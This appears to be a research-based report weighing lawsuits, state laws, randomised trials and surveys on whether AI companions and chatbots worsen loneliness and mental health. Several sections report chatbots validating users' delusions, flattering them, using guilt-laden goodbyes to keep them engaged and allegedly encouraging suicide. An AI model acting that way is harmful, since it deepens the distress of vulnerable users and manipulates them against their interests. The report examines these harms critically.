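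The APA accepts part of this argument. In its advisory, it acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private or psychologically safe outlet for some young people, such as those who face stigma or live in an unsafe home. It also cites studies that link wellness chatbots with lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety. Those studies don't cover general-purpose chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence that a companion such as Character.AI has similar benefits.

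Companions may also help people who find conversation frightening. Someone with social anxiety avoids talking to strangers for fear of an embarrassing mistake, and so never learns that most mistakes matter little. With an AI, they can try an opening line ten times without risking embarrassment. The APA lists practising social introductions as a possible use, as long as the patient goes on to practise with people.

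In the Common Sense Media survey, almost two in five teenagers who used AI companions said they had practised skills with them, such as starting a conversation, apologising or standing up for themselves, and then used those skills in real life. The survey can't show whether those real-life conversations went any better.

This argument and Rojas Estapé's both start from the premise that getting on with people takes practice, but they reach opposite conclusions because they differ on what users do next. A companion helps people if they use what they have rehearsed when they go to a party, and harms them if the rehearsal becomes a reason to stay at home. Some users could easily do the first and others the second, and an average across all users would then hide both the benefit and the harm.

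Earlier alarms about new media are another reason for doubt. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Early research on the internet is a closer parallel. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that people who used the internet more in their first year or two online became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers followed up with the same group a few years later, most of these effects had disappeared. In a new sample, heavier use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and worse ones for introverts.

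That history is a good reason not to treat early findings about companions as permanent. It is weaker evidence that companions are safe, because radio serials couldn't reply to their listeners. The experts on a panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* agreed that chatbots may do harm that articles and videos can't, because chatbots simulate a relationship and the emotions that go with it.

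### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Much of the public fear comes from individual deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had been struggling with his mental health and had held sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders.

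The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). They disclosed no terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

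The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave both sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, so no jury has weighed the evidence on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October would normally pause any remaining lawsuits against the company.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide and systematically isolated him from his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

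The Raines' case has not reached trial. In January 2026 a judge coordinated it with 12 others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), so that one San Francisco court could handle the evidence and legal questions they share. All of them concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains. By August another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the lawyers who will lead the families' cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight states filed their own suit against OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

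### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

In other cases, families or patients allege that a chatbot agreed with a delusion. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the estate's case is going ahead in federal court, separately from the coordinated state cases. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

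Doctors have also published clinical reports, which tend to give more medical background than lawsuits do. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs contained replies that encouraged the belief and assured her she wasn't crazy. She had been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

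The woman recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she relapsed, after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Doctors have better grounds for blaming something if the symptoms go away when it is removed and return when it is reintroduced. But several possible causes changed together here, so the sequence can't show how much the chatbot mattered.

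By September 2026, “AI psychosis” was familiar enough that the American Psychological Association's magazine ran an article about it for psychologists, *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026).

### What a case can and cannot show

A case can show how harm might happen, and chat logs are unusually good evidence for this because they record what the chatbot wrote and when. If a man writes that his mother is spying on him and the chatbot agrees, the log shows that a chatbot can respond that way. The delusion cases are extreme examples that support Ayub's point about flattery.

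It is much harder to show that the person would have been safe without the chatbot. The Raines and OpenAI draw on the same chat history, and lawyers on each side choose the passages that help their case. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still make things worse in other messages.

Cases can't show how often harm happens either, because they include only some of the people who were harmed and none of those who weren't. ChatGPT has about a billion monthly users. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would have talked to it about their despair. The number of lawsuits doesn't show that harm is rare, though, because many families never see the chat logs and most never sue.

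In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been ill or suicidal anyway, so the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

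Researchers still disagree about the size of the problem. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, including suicide. The National Academy of Medicine panel concluded that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

The cases also differ from what the specialists in La Nación's story fear. Setzer, Soelberg and the others were in crisis, while Rojas Estapé describes ordinary users gradually losing patience, which would not lead to a lawsuit. Most of these cases also involve ChatGPT, whose hours Sensor Tower does not count in its companion total.

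### Safeguards and the new state laws

The main safeguards are state laws and Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chats for teenagers. Garcia campaigned for California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. New York had passed a law on AI companions earlier that year, and both states added further safeguards in 2026.

| Law | Start | Main requirements | Provision on time |
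|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law (2025) | November 2025 | A procedure for responding to suicidal users; notices that the companion is not human | The notice repeats every three hours of continuous use |
| California SB 243 (2025) | January 2026 | Similar rules, plus limits on sexual content for minors | Known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours |
| New York S9051B (2026) | January 2027 | A ban on twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors | No cap on hours reported |
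| California child-safety law (2026) | Signed September 2026 | Assessments of risks to children and independent audits | No cap on hours reported |

Neither of the 2025 laws limits how long anyone can use a companion. Few users will see the three-hour reminders, since even the average of about two hours a day that Character.AI's chief executive gave is too short to trigger one. The reminders will mostly reach people who talk to a companion for a whole afternoon or night. Those users have the most reason to take a break, but they may also be the least likely to take one because of a notice.

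New York's new law could affect time spent more, because it restricts how chatbots are designed. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, a chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with them. The law also restricts the use of things a child confided earlier, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. The bill's sponsor had objected to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, using guilt to keep them talking.

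Banning only the use of guilt to keep users from leaving would hardly change how much time people spend with AI companions, since manipulative goodbyes seem to add only a few seconds to the average conversation. Restrictions on memory and simulated affection could have a much larger effect, because they apply to every conversation and remove much of what distinguishes a companion from an assistant.

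The law also covers chatbots other than companion apps if they give "ongoing, adaptive responses", and exempts only those that serve narrow purposes such as customer service, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). ChatGPT would very probably count. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but several of the law's categories are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that encourages a child by praising their essay might be breaking the law.

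LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that doesn't require government identification. Until a provider has checked someone's age, it must treat them as a minor. Adults in New York who refuse the check will therefore get the restricted version too, and some may spend less time with it.

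## What controlled experiments show

Randomised experiments can estimate how a group of people would have fared without a chatbot, which lawsuits and clinical reports can't show. In experiments, people feel less lonely right after talking to an AI companion, but this relief mostly doesn't accumulate over two to four weeks. In the largest trial, people who had daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier. In the newest trial, people became less lonely when they gave up ChatGPT, though few of them had mainly used it for company.

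### Relief after a single conversation

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after spending 15 minutes with an AI companion or on another activity. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also worked better than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions.

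The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little, and one that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it the most. The relief therefore depends on what the chatbot writes, not just on having something to do for 15 minutes.

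De Freitas and colleagues think AI companions work mainly by making people feel heard. This explanation is less certain than the relief itself, because the researchers could randomly assign how the chatbot behaved but not whether people felt heard. People who were already starting to feel better may have been more likely to say that the chatbot had listened.

Asking people about loneliness twice in 15 minutes also reveals what the study is about, and some participants may report an improvement because they think the researchers want one. The 2024 working paper of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes a further study that asked only after the conversation, and participants who talked to the companion still reported less loneliness than the others. Participants could still guess that a friendly chatbot was meant to cheer them up, but they had no earlier answer to improve on.

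### Whether the relief lasts

In a longer study, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and again found that the conversations reduced loneliness. But relief after each conversation doesn't necessarily make people less lonely over time, because they can return to their usual level of loneliness by the next evening.

A longer trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared a chatbot with a person. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted another student and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media figures cited in The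 Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

UBC News reports that the chatbot eased students' negative moods but didn't make them less lonely. It expressed more empathy than the human partners but didn't do as well as they did, which suggests that feeling heard isn't enough to reduce loneliness for good. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, thinks the chatbot failed because people can't give it anything back. Students were more likely to return a person's support than a chatbot's.

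The comparison put the chatbot at a disadvantage in some ways. According to the review of companion research, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student in the first term is also a possible friend, whereas participants in De Freitas and colleagues' study talked to a stranger for 15 minutes. This could explain why a companion matched a stranger in that study but did worse than a fellow student in this one.

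In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation because the researchers didn't assign anyone to see it that way.

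A trial this small could easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and for two equal groups the smallest one they can detect that reliably is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(2 / number of people in each group)

With about 91 people in each group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was 0.41, which is close to a medium effect. Replika could therefore have made people somewhat more or less lonely without the trial detecting it. Guingrich and Graziano also told participants, for security, not to share sensitive or identifiable information with Replika. This was sensible, but it discouraged the confiding that many people want from a companion.

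Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person. The AI group nevertheless found the conversations pleasant.

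The plan for *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026) was registered three weeks before the conversations began, which makes it harder to pick out only the most striking results. The researchers measured loneliness with the three-question UCLA scale and mood by asking people how happy and how depressed they had felt the day before. A rise in "depressive affect" means that people reported feeling more depressed, not that doctors diagnosed more depression.

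Fréget and colleagues expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If the true effect were that small, only about 52 per cent of the AI group would be lonelier than the control group's average, and few people would notice the difference.

The main weakness is that the control group did nothing new. Someone who spends time every day on their personal problems may dwell on them more, whether they talk to a chatbot, write in a diary or confide in a friend. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, much of the harm may come from the rumination, and a chatbot that steered people towards other subjects might do less harm.

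Some participants asked to talk to an AI every day will not have done so, and some of the control group used AI for personal matters anyway. Both would make the two groups more alike, so the conversations probably had a larger effect than the comparison shows. However, participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has to think of something personal to tell an AI every day may become more aware of being lonely, which could raise their loneliness score even if little else in their life has changed.

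### Heavy use and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial that La Nación cites. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

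Participants who used ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use it.

La Nación's story, which GDA carried, links loneliness to daily voice conversations, but the paper links it to total use, whether by text or voice. Voice was among the conditions the researchers assigned, and it made no detectable difference. The story also infers that heavy use displaces human connection, which the correlation cannot show.

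Adjusting for how lonely people were on the first day doesn't solve the problem. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also finish the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on her.

The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier overall, since every group used it. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers reported that participants were less lonely on average after four weeks, especially those with the engaging voice. The average drop could have come from the time of year or from taking part in a study, rather than from ChatGPT. The researchers could compare the engaging-voice group with other groups, but the revised paper reports no significant effect of the voice on loneliness.

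Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, and even the most active averaged less than half an hour. The average companion app user probably spends 20 to 50 minutes a day on the app. So the trial is decent evidence that a few minutes of voice chat are no worse than a few minutes of text, but it can't show how spending every evening on Character.AI affects someone.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of how hard an AI tries to form a relationship, a feature that matters more for companion apps. The trials involved about 3,500 people, some of whom used the AI for a month. The researchers made the same model seek or avoid a relationship with the user by adding more or less of a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal calculations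 to push its replies in one direction.

People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions of the model. Attachment was strongest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking and weaker at higher levels. Companion app users may react similarly to pleading goodbyes, which made people more inclined to quit in De Freitas and colleagues' earlier experiment. A company that wants attached users would do best with a companion that is warm but only moderately relationship-seeking.

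Separation distress, meaning how upset people would be to lose the AI, rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions. It rose by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, that comes to about 10 points for a model set one unit above neutral, compared with about 8 for a neutral one:

4 × (1.92 + 0.61) ≈ 10.1

4 × 1.92 ≈ 7.7

Only the difference of about 2.4 points is a randomised result. The rise that all users shared could partly reflect growing familiarity with the study or its questions. If that rise is real, most of the distress comes from using a conversational AI for a month, and the relationship-seeking manner adds about a quarter of the total. People also became more attached over the month even as the quality of the relationship declined, so continued use is poor evidence that a companion is still making its user happy.

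### Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot to use, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of giving up AI assistants. In May and June 2026, the researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device.

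Taking ChatGPT away suits the study of a product that people already use. Giving it to newcomers shows the effect of starting, but someone who has used it for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help long ago. Taking it away shows whether such habits return. The one-day group also gave up access and received some payment, so the two groups' experiences were more alike than if one had kept using ChatGPT as usual.

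The researchers compared how much each group changed from the start. They report the difference in standard deviations, so readers can interpret the figures much like Cohen's d. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if giving up AI had no effect.

| Outcome | Fourteen-day group compared with one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
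| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of social interactions a day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The effect on loneliness is small, about one point on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. About 54 per cent of the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than the one-day group's average. Based on the p-value, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Few people would notice an effect this small, which fits with the Pew survey in which most chatbot users said that AI neither helps nor hurts their relationships.

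In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI did not spend significantly more time socialising than the other group on average over the fortnight, but the difference grew significantly, by about 0.024 standard deviations a day. The paper's abstract states that giving up AI significantly increased the time people spent socialising, which is true only of this trend. If the difference grew in a straight line, it started at about zero and reached nearly 0.3 standard deviations by the last day. That is plausible, since both groups were off AI on the first day and it takes time to arrange to see people.

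Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. About 8 per cent of the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people in this way, 19 per cent mentioned seeking more contact with others, and 9 per cent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Overall, 42 per cent described better social interactions, 42 per cent reported little or no change, and 9 per cent described worse or mixed interactions.

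Zhao and colleagues also tested whether socialising explains the fall in loneliness. People who spent more time with others after one week, or were happier with that time, tended to be less lonely at the end. The researchers attribute a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations to the extra time and 0.054 to the greater satisfaction. These figures are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers assigned the break from AI, not the amount of socialising. Someone who starts to feel less lonely for another reason may also go out more.

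Loneliness fell more during the break among people who had used ChatGPT for longer than among newer users. How much time people spent on it each day made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with reading the OpenAI and MIT correlation as harm that increases with every extra minute of use, because the heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT becomes part of people's routines over the years, which may matter more than how many minutes they spend on it. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates would make a real pattern harder to see.

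The trial's biggest weakness is that more people dropped out of the one-day group. About 26 per cent of them didn't complete the final survey of the main study, compared with 14 per cent of the fourteen-day group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus instead of less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. For this to explain the whole effect, the gap between them would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming that dropouts from the fourteen-day group were like those who remained:

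0.257 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10

A gap that large is possible but not very likely, and the researchers got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts. About 19 per cent of those who finished the fourteen-day condition broke the rules by using AI at some point, which probably made the measured effect a little too small.

Participants' expectations are harder to control for. Nobody can give up ChatGPT without knowing it, and people who believe that a break from technology is healthy may report feeling more connected. But participants reported no improvement in mood or wider well-being, although the same belief should have raised those scores too. This makes expectations a less likely explanation for the result, but doesn't rule them out.

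Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely. The estimated effect was 0.16 standard deviations, larger than during the break, but the margins of error overlap so much that the effect may not have grown. Participants were free to use AI again by then, but those who had given it up for two weeks reported using it less than the others. ChatGPT's records for the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use. The lasting effect may come from new social habits, less AI use, or both.

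#### Why the trial says more about assistants than companions

Most participants (84 per cent) used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3 per cent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. They therefore mostly gave up help with tasks. Without ChatGPT to suggest a recipe, the obvious substitute is to ask a person, and the request can turn into a conversation. Someone who stops acting out fantasy stories on Character.AI has no similar request to make. They may phone a relative, but they may also watch a series or play a game.

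Companion users could therefore gain less from stopping than these participants did. They could also gain more, if a companion takes up evenings they would otherwise spend with friends, or end up lonelier, if it was their main source of comfort. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude many of those most attached to a companion.

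Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that even asking an AI assistant for a recipe can compete with human company. If so, AI's effect on the time people spend together may depend less on the 705 million companion hours than on the much larger number of hours Americans spend on assistants.

### Why the results differ

The table below leaves out the trials by Fang, Liu and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, which compared versions of AI with one another.

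| Experiment | AI group | Comparison group | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes with a companion | Watched YouTube | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes with a companion | Talked to a stranger | About equally lonely straight afterwards |
| UBC Psychology | Two weeks with a supportive chatbot | Wrote one sentence a day | About the same change in loneliness |
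| UBC Psychology | Two weeks with a supportive chatbot | Texted a fellow student | Smaller fall in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks with Replika | Played word games | No significant difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks of daily personal conversations | Carried on as usual | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up assistants for only one day | Gave them up for two weeks | Lonelier |

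A chatbot can relieve a person's loneliness in the short term and still make it worse over time. Suppose a woman's loneliness score drops from 50 to 43 whenever she talks to a chatbot, but over a month she sees her friends a little less and her usual score rises to 51. Researchers would find a clear benefit if they measured her loneliness before and after a conversation, but slight harm if they measured it at the start and end of the month. De Freitas and colleagues mostly made the first kind of measurement, and Fréget and colleagues made the second.

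The comparison activity matters as much as the length of the study. Both of Guingrich and Graziano's groups gave up ten minutes a day, one to Replika and the other to word games. If Replika does harm mainly by taking up time, their trial would not detect that harm, because both groups lost the same amount. The French control group gave up no time, so the same loss would show up as harm in that study.

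Sample size could explain the rest of the gap between those two trials. If daily conversations with AI increase loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with 183 people will usually find no significant effect, while one with 12,000 will almost certainly find one. The same small effect may therefore underlie both the Replika trial's null result and the increased loneliness in the French trial.

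The products also differed. De Freitas and colleagues built a companion to be warm and attentive, and their results suggest these qualities matter most for immediate relief. The French participants could use any AI tool, and many probably chose a general-purpose assistant not designed for companionship. But a better companion might not have prevented the harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, warmer chatbots also made people more attached, and attachment could make it harder to leave the chatbot for a friend.

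Flattery may be another difference between products. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Its title is close to Rojas Estapé's prediction about relationships without friction. Like Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and her co-authors found little change in overall well-being. A chatbot could therefore make other people seem more tiresome without making users noticeably unhappier, at least over a few weeks.

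Finally, researchers often study people who didn't ask for a companion. A French office worker who has to think of something personal to tell an AI every evening may find it a chore, but someone who chose Replika because she lives alone may find it comforting. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. They may have had fewer people to see, so the chatbot would have replaced less time with others. But people who accept a chatbot when they are at their loneliest will often feel somewhat better later anyway, so a fall in loneliness is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

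People who choose companions could also be more vulnerable than average. Those who most want company may be the ones who become attached and neglect other relationships. An average effect from a trial of ordinary adults can't show which of these is more common among the people who account for most companion hours. None of these trials recruited schoolchildren, although much of the public concern is about them.

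The longest of these trials lasted about a month. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, but they didn't assign anyone to use or avoid a chatbot.

Repeating Zhao and colleagues' trial with established users of Character.AI or Replika would give a more direct answer. The trial would need to last longer than two weeks, because people attached to a companion may feel worse when they first lose it. If they were lonelier after three days but less lonely after two months, a short trial would make the companion look helpful when users were mainly having trouble giving it up.

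## What studies of existing users show

Adults who use Character.AI mainly for company report lower well-being than its other users, and adults who chat with AI romantic partners report more depression and loneliness than those who don't. Unlike participants in most experiments, these people chose to use AI this way, and some have done so for years. But without random assignment, these studies can't establish whether such use lowers well-being, low well-being leads to such use, or something else affects both.

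More than one of these can be true. The best study that followed people over time found some evidence for each of the first two.

### How an app that helps can have lonelier users

The Wheatley Institute's first survey of romantic AI use found the starkest contrast between users and non-users. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, over half of the men who used AI for romantic or sexual purposes were at risk of depression on a standard questionnaire, and over half were very lonely. Both shares were almost double those for other men. Among women who used AI this way, over 60 per cent were at risk of depression and 52 per cent were very lonely.

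The differences look much smaller in the journal version of the study, described in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025). After the researchers accounted for age, sex, social media use and religious attendance, people who chatted with AI partners or viewed AI pornography scored only slightly higher for depression and slightly lower for life satisfaction. One likely reason is that users are younger than non-users, and young adults report more depression in general.

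Brian Willoughby, who led the survey, told Dolan that the direction of the link is unclear, but that the researchers found no evidence that AI helps people feel less alone. A cross-sectional survey, which questions everyone once, could easily miss such a benefit. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are very lonely and much more likely than the rest to use a companion app. Even if the app lowered every user's loneliness by 2 points on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale, users could still be lonelier on average than non-users.

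| Invented group | People | Loneliness without the app | Number who use the app | Users' loneliness with the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lonely | 200 | 55 | 80 | 53 |
| Less lonely | 800 | 35 | 40 | 33 |

A researcher who surveyed all 1,000 would find these averages:

users: (80 × 53 + 40 × 33) / 120 ≈ 46.3

non-users: (120 × 55 + 760 × 35) / 880 ≈ 37.7

Users of an app can be lonelier than non-users even if the app has helped every one of them. If users would have been 10.6 points lonelier than non-users without the app, and it made each of them 2 points less lonely, the gap would be 8.6 points. If it instead made each user 2 points lonelier, the gap would be 12.6 points. A researcher who sees only one of these gaps can't tell how much of it existed before anyone installed the app.

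In this example, comparing very lonely users with very lonely non-users would show the true effect, because 53 is 2 points below 55. In practice, this comparison requires knowing how lonely people were before they started. Adjusting for age or social media use solves the problem only if they fully explain the earlier difference in loneliness, which is unlikely.

### Character.AI users who want company

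Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, compared survey responses from 1,131 American adults who had used the companion app Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Of these adults, 237 also donated chats, nearly 465,000 messages in all, so the researchers could check how people described their use against what they had typed.

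The well-being score was the average of people's answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. The 12 per cent who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app scored 0.48 points lower than the rest, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. People who described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner scored 0.32 points lower. Well-being was also lower among people whose donated chats included more companionship. The pattern appears in all three measures, so it probably doesn't come from how people chose to label themselves.

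The size of the gap depends on what else the researchers control for. The gap is 0.48 points in a model that controls for how intensively people used chatbots, and 0.22 points in one that controls instead for the number of close friends and relatives. In the second model, a one-standard-deviation difference in the number of close friends and relatives is associated with a 0.49-point difference in well-being, more than twice the gap.

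People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. However, only one of the seven questions about intensity was about time, so this doesn't show that longer hours are good for people. Five were about emotional connection and how far chatbots had become part of daily life, and cheerful people may answer those more enthusiastically.

Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among intensive users. It would be easy to conclude that lonely people get worse the more they use the app, but the figures don't show that. For each standard deviation of extra intensity, well-being differed by:

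people with other main reasons: +0.30

people who mainly wanted company: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Among users who wanted company, intensive users therefore reported about the same well-being as lighter users. The gap between users who wanted company and those with other reasons for using the app was wider among intensive users because those with other reasons reported higher well-being than their lighter-use counterparts.

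The pattern for self-disclosure, meaning willingness to share personal thoughts and feelings with a chatbot, is more worrying:

people with other main reasons: +0.08

people who mainly wanted company: 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

Among those who wanted company, the people who confided most were clearly worse off. But people in distress also have more to confide, and 18 per cent of the most revealing conversations involved suicidal thoughts. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions, so both need to be confirmed in another sample.

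People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company, which fits the idea that loneliness leads to use. Using it for company was linked to lower well-being about as strongly among these people as among others. The link should have been weaker for them if AI companions made up for missing friends. The app could still have helped them, because the survey doesn't show how they would have felt without it.

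The researchers acknowledge that the study can't separate the three explanations. Stanford University, where most of them work, emphasised only one explanation in the headline of its announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Like any survey of current users, the study also leaves out people who tried the app and stopped using it.

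### Following the same people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers compare each person's answers over time and see which change came first. Lifelong shyness may explain why someone is lonelier than average in every survey, but it can't explain why she is lonelier in October than in June.

Folk and Dunn used this approach in a year-long study. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered up to four surveys, four months apart. Each time, they said how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, including for company and for advice on life decisions.

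People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. These findings support the idea of a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier.

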